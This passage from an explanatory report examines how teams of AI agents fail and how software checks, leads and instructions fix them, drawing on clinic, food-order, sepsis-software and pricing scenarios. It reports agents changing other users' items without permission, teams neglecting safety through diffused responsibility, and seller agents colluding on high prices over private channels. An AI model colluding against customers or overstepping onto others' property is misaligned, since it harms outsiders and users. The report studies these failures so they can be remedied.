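After the teams received new instructions, their success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both teams then scored higher than their coordinators, which had scored 84.3% and 74.2%, but the coordinators had not received the new instructions.

The other combinations of instructions all told agents to insist on a same-day visit, and Opus 5 scored between 93.8% and 95.4% with each. Sonnet 5 dropped to 82.9% when advice about searching the calendar replaced the instruction to act on what other callers said. These results suggest that Opus 5 mainly needed to be firmer, while Sonnet 5 also needed help connecting facts from different calls.

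Such instructions require someone who knows the right procedure and controls every agent's prompt, which a clinic has. But Paliskara and colleagues tested the instructions on the same 24 scenarios in which they had studied the failures, so a clinic with different problems might gain less. The score also covers only urgent patients and the people they displace, so it wouldn't directly penalise an agent that started moving routine appointments for callers who could have waited.

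### Checks built into the software

Many group orders failed because an agent placed the order before reading its messages. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with different fixes, and also with no fix, since some would succeed the next time by luck.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
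| The same, plus notes on each item and approval from each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages recovered 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with a baseline of 45.5%, so the check accounts for about 28 percentage points. Appointing a lead agent to control the order made almost no difference, because having control doesn't make the agent read its messages.

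Written rules were weaker than checks that the software enforced. In new runs, agents received house rules, including one against changing another person's items before hearing from that person's agent. The share of runs that honoured the special request rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, compared with 88% and 75% with the coordinators. Over 90% of harmful changes to other people's items still broke the rule about hearing from the other agent first.

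### Who can put a fix in place

No single fix worked for every team because the teams lacked different things. The compute-budget teams had nobody to decide which jobs mattered most, so a lead helped. In the merge queue, someone had to decide early what to leave out. The clinic agents had to start acting on what they knew, while the agents ordering food needed to read first. A designer has to find out why a team fails before choosing a remedy, and may have to check again after changing the model.

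The fixes also require different kinds of authority. The owner of an ordering platform can block an order without knowing anything about the agents that use the platform. Rewriting every agent's instructions requires control over all the agents, which a single company may have but a marketplace usually doesn't.

A lead requires the most authority. Among independent owners, nobody has the right to appoint one, and each owner would prefer a lead that favours their own user, so the agents would have to bargain again, this time over who decides. Paliskara and colleagues accept that a lead won't always be available in systems that nobody designed as a whole.

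A mediator may be the closest substitute, because each owner can read the mediator's plan and choose whether to take part. The owners would still have to agree on a plan. In CoopEval, the experimenters' software ran a vote and broke ties at random. Independent owners would first need to accept a procedure like this.

### Making one agent responsible

Even when all agents share a goal, a team may do better if one agent is clearly responsible for the whole result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. Both had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

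The task had two incompatible targets. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if all the others were discharged, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and savings, and Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's choice as the standard.

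Teams of Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. For the task of building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other models. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, therefore poorly predicts how it will behave in another kind of team.

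Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various ways to close the gap. The most reliable was to combine a safety lead with a safety document. The lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, and it described what a safe result would be.

The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after accounting for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

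| Change | Gain | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 (unclear) | 3 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 12 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column. This is the main evidence for diffusion of responsibility, in which nobody checks the whole system. The safety lead seems to have restored that checking. The document probably made agents more cautious in writing their own parts, but it did not lead to more testing.

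Making one agent responsible for safety, with the power to act on it, worked best. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible did not reliably help, even though the wording was much the same as in the lead's instructions. Asking them to report concerns to the manager did not reliably help either, nor did having agents review one another's work, even with an explicit focus on safety.

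The evidence for why the lead helps is weaker than the evidence that it does. Another Claude model read the transcripts and judged who had tested, noticed or fixed something, while knowing how each run had turned out. In the recommender task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The lead and document together still helped in that task, though they only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. All five models came from Anthropic.

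A safety lead also suits a team with one owner much better than a group of independent agents. The lead's permission to change any file is useful when everyone is building the same product. If the files belonged to different users, it would let the lead interfere in the way some agents in the compute-budget scenarios did without being asked.

### The same tools can support collusion

The strongest objection to making agents better at cooperating is that they may cooperate against someone else. In the traveller's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues count it as a success when two sellers both charge the highest price, but the game leaves out the customers, who would lose by paying it. Repetition, mediation and contracts all brought the sellers to that price after selection.

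Anthropic's pricing game put three to eight agents in a similar position, as sellers who all paid the same wholesale price of 10. In standard theory, a seller who slightly undercuts the others wins all the customers, so competition drives the price down to about the wholesale cost. The agents anticipated this, and in the first round one of them wrote over the private channel that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

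Repeated play can keep prices high for the same reason that it can keep contributions high. Suppose n sellers share a profit equally until one undercuts the rest, after which a permanent price war leaves everyone with nothing. Undercutting wins the whole profit once, and keeping to the high price earns one nth of it in every round. The high price is stable if the chance of another round is at least:

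1 − 1/n

The threshold is about 67% for three sellers and 88% for eight. Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, but agents that expect to meet in the same market every day will easily pass either threshold. Visibility also helps agents collude, since Anthropic's agents were able to match prices using only the public listings.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions at company headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

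Profit margins rose after stations adopted the software. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported that this happened only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the gains had come from better predictions of demand, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that competition weakened.

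The study shows that margins can rise outside the laboratory after firms adopt pricing programs. It doesn't prove that the programs had agreed on anything, or even learned to punish price cuts. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, say only that adoption "may have softened competition". The software also predates current language models, so the study can't show how common collusion will be among newer agents.

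### Separating useful cooperation from harm to outsiders

Evaluators can judge an arrangement by its effects on everyone, including people who take no part in it. Tewolde argues that they should check who benefits and who is made worse off, and should not assume that more cooperation is safer.

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are colleagues who share a budget, and the contract affects nobody else. It raises their total payoff from 2 to 4, so there is little to object to. Now suppose they are sellers, and cooperating means charging a high price. The sellers gain the same 2 points, but their customers lose 3 because they pay more and some stop buying. The contract and the agents' reasoning are identical in both cases, so a test that leaves out the customers' payoffs will score the two arrangements equally.

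A rule could instead target the means of collusion, for example by banning private channels between competing sellers. Such a ban is easy to state and would have stopped the explicit price floors in Anthropic's game, but not the price matching. Hiding the public listings might have stopped that, but customers need them to compare prices. Agents on a team need to see one another's actions to share a budget fairly, but the same visibility can help sellers notice and punish a price cut. A designer may therefore want to give agents more visibility within a team and less between competing sellers.

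Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", modelled on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. A card would list an arrangement's requirements, its theoretical guarantees, how well it performed and any harm testers observed. This would help a platform owner choose between arrangements, but it couldn't stop an owner who profits from higher prices from choosing a harmful one.

Judging by effects is difficult because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and higher prices may come from collusion or from higher costs. In the German study, the researchers had to infer from price movements alone when each station started using the software. If sellers had to disclose which pricing agents they use and when they adopted them, regulators could make the same comparison with much less guesswork.
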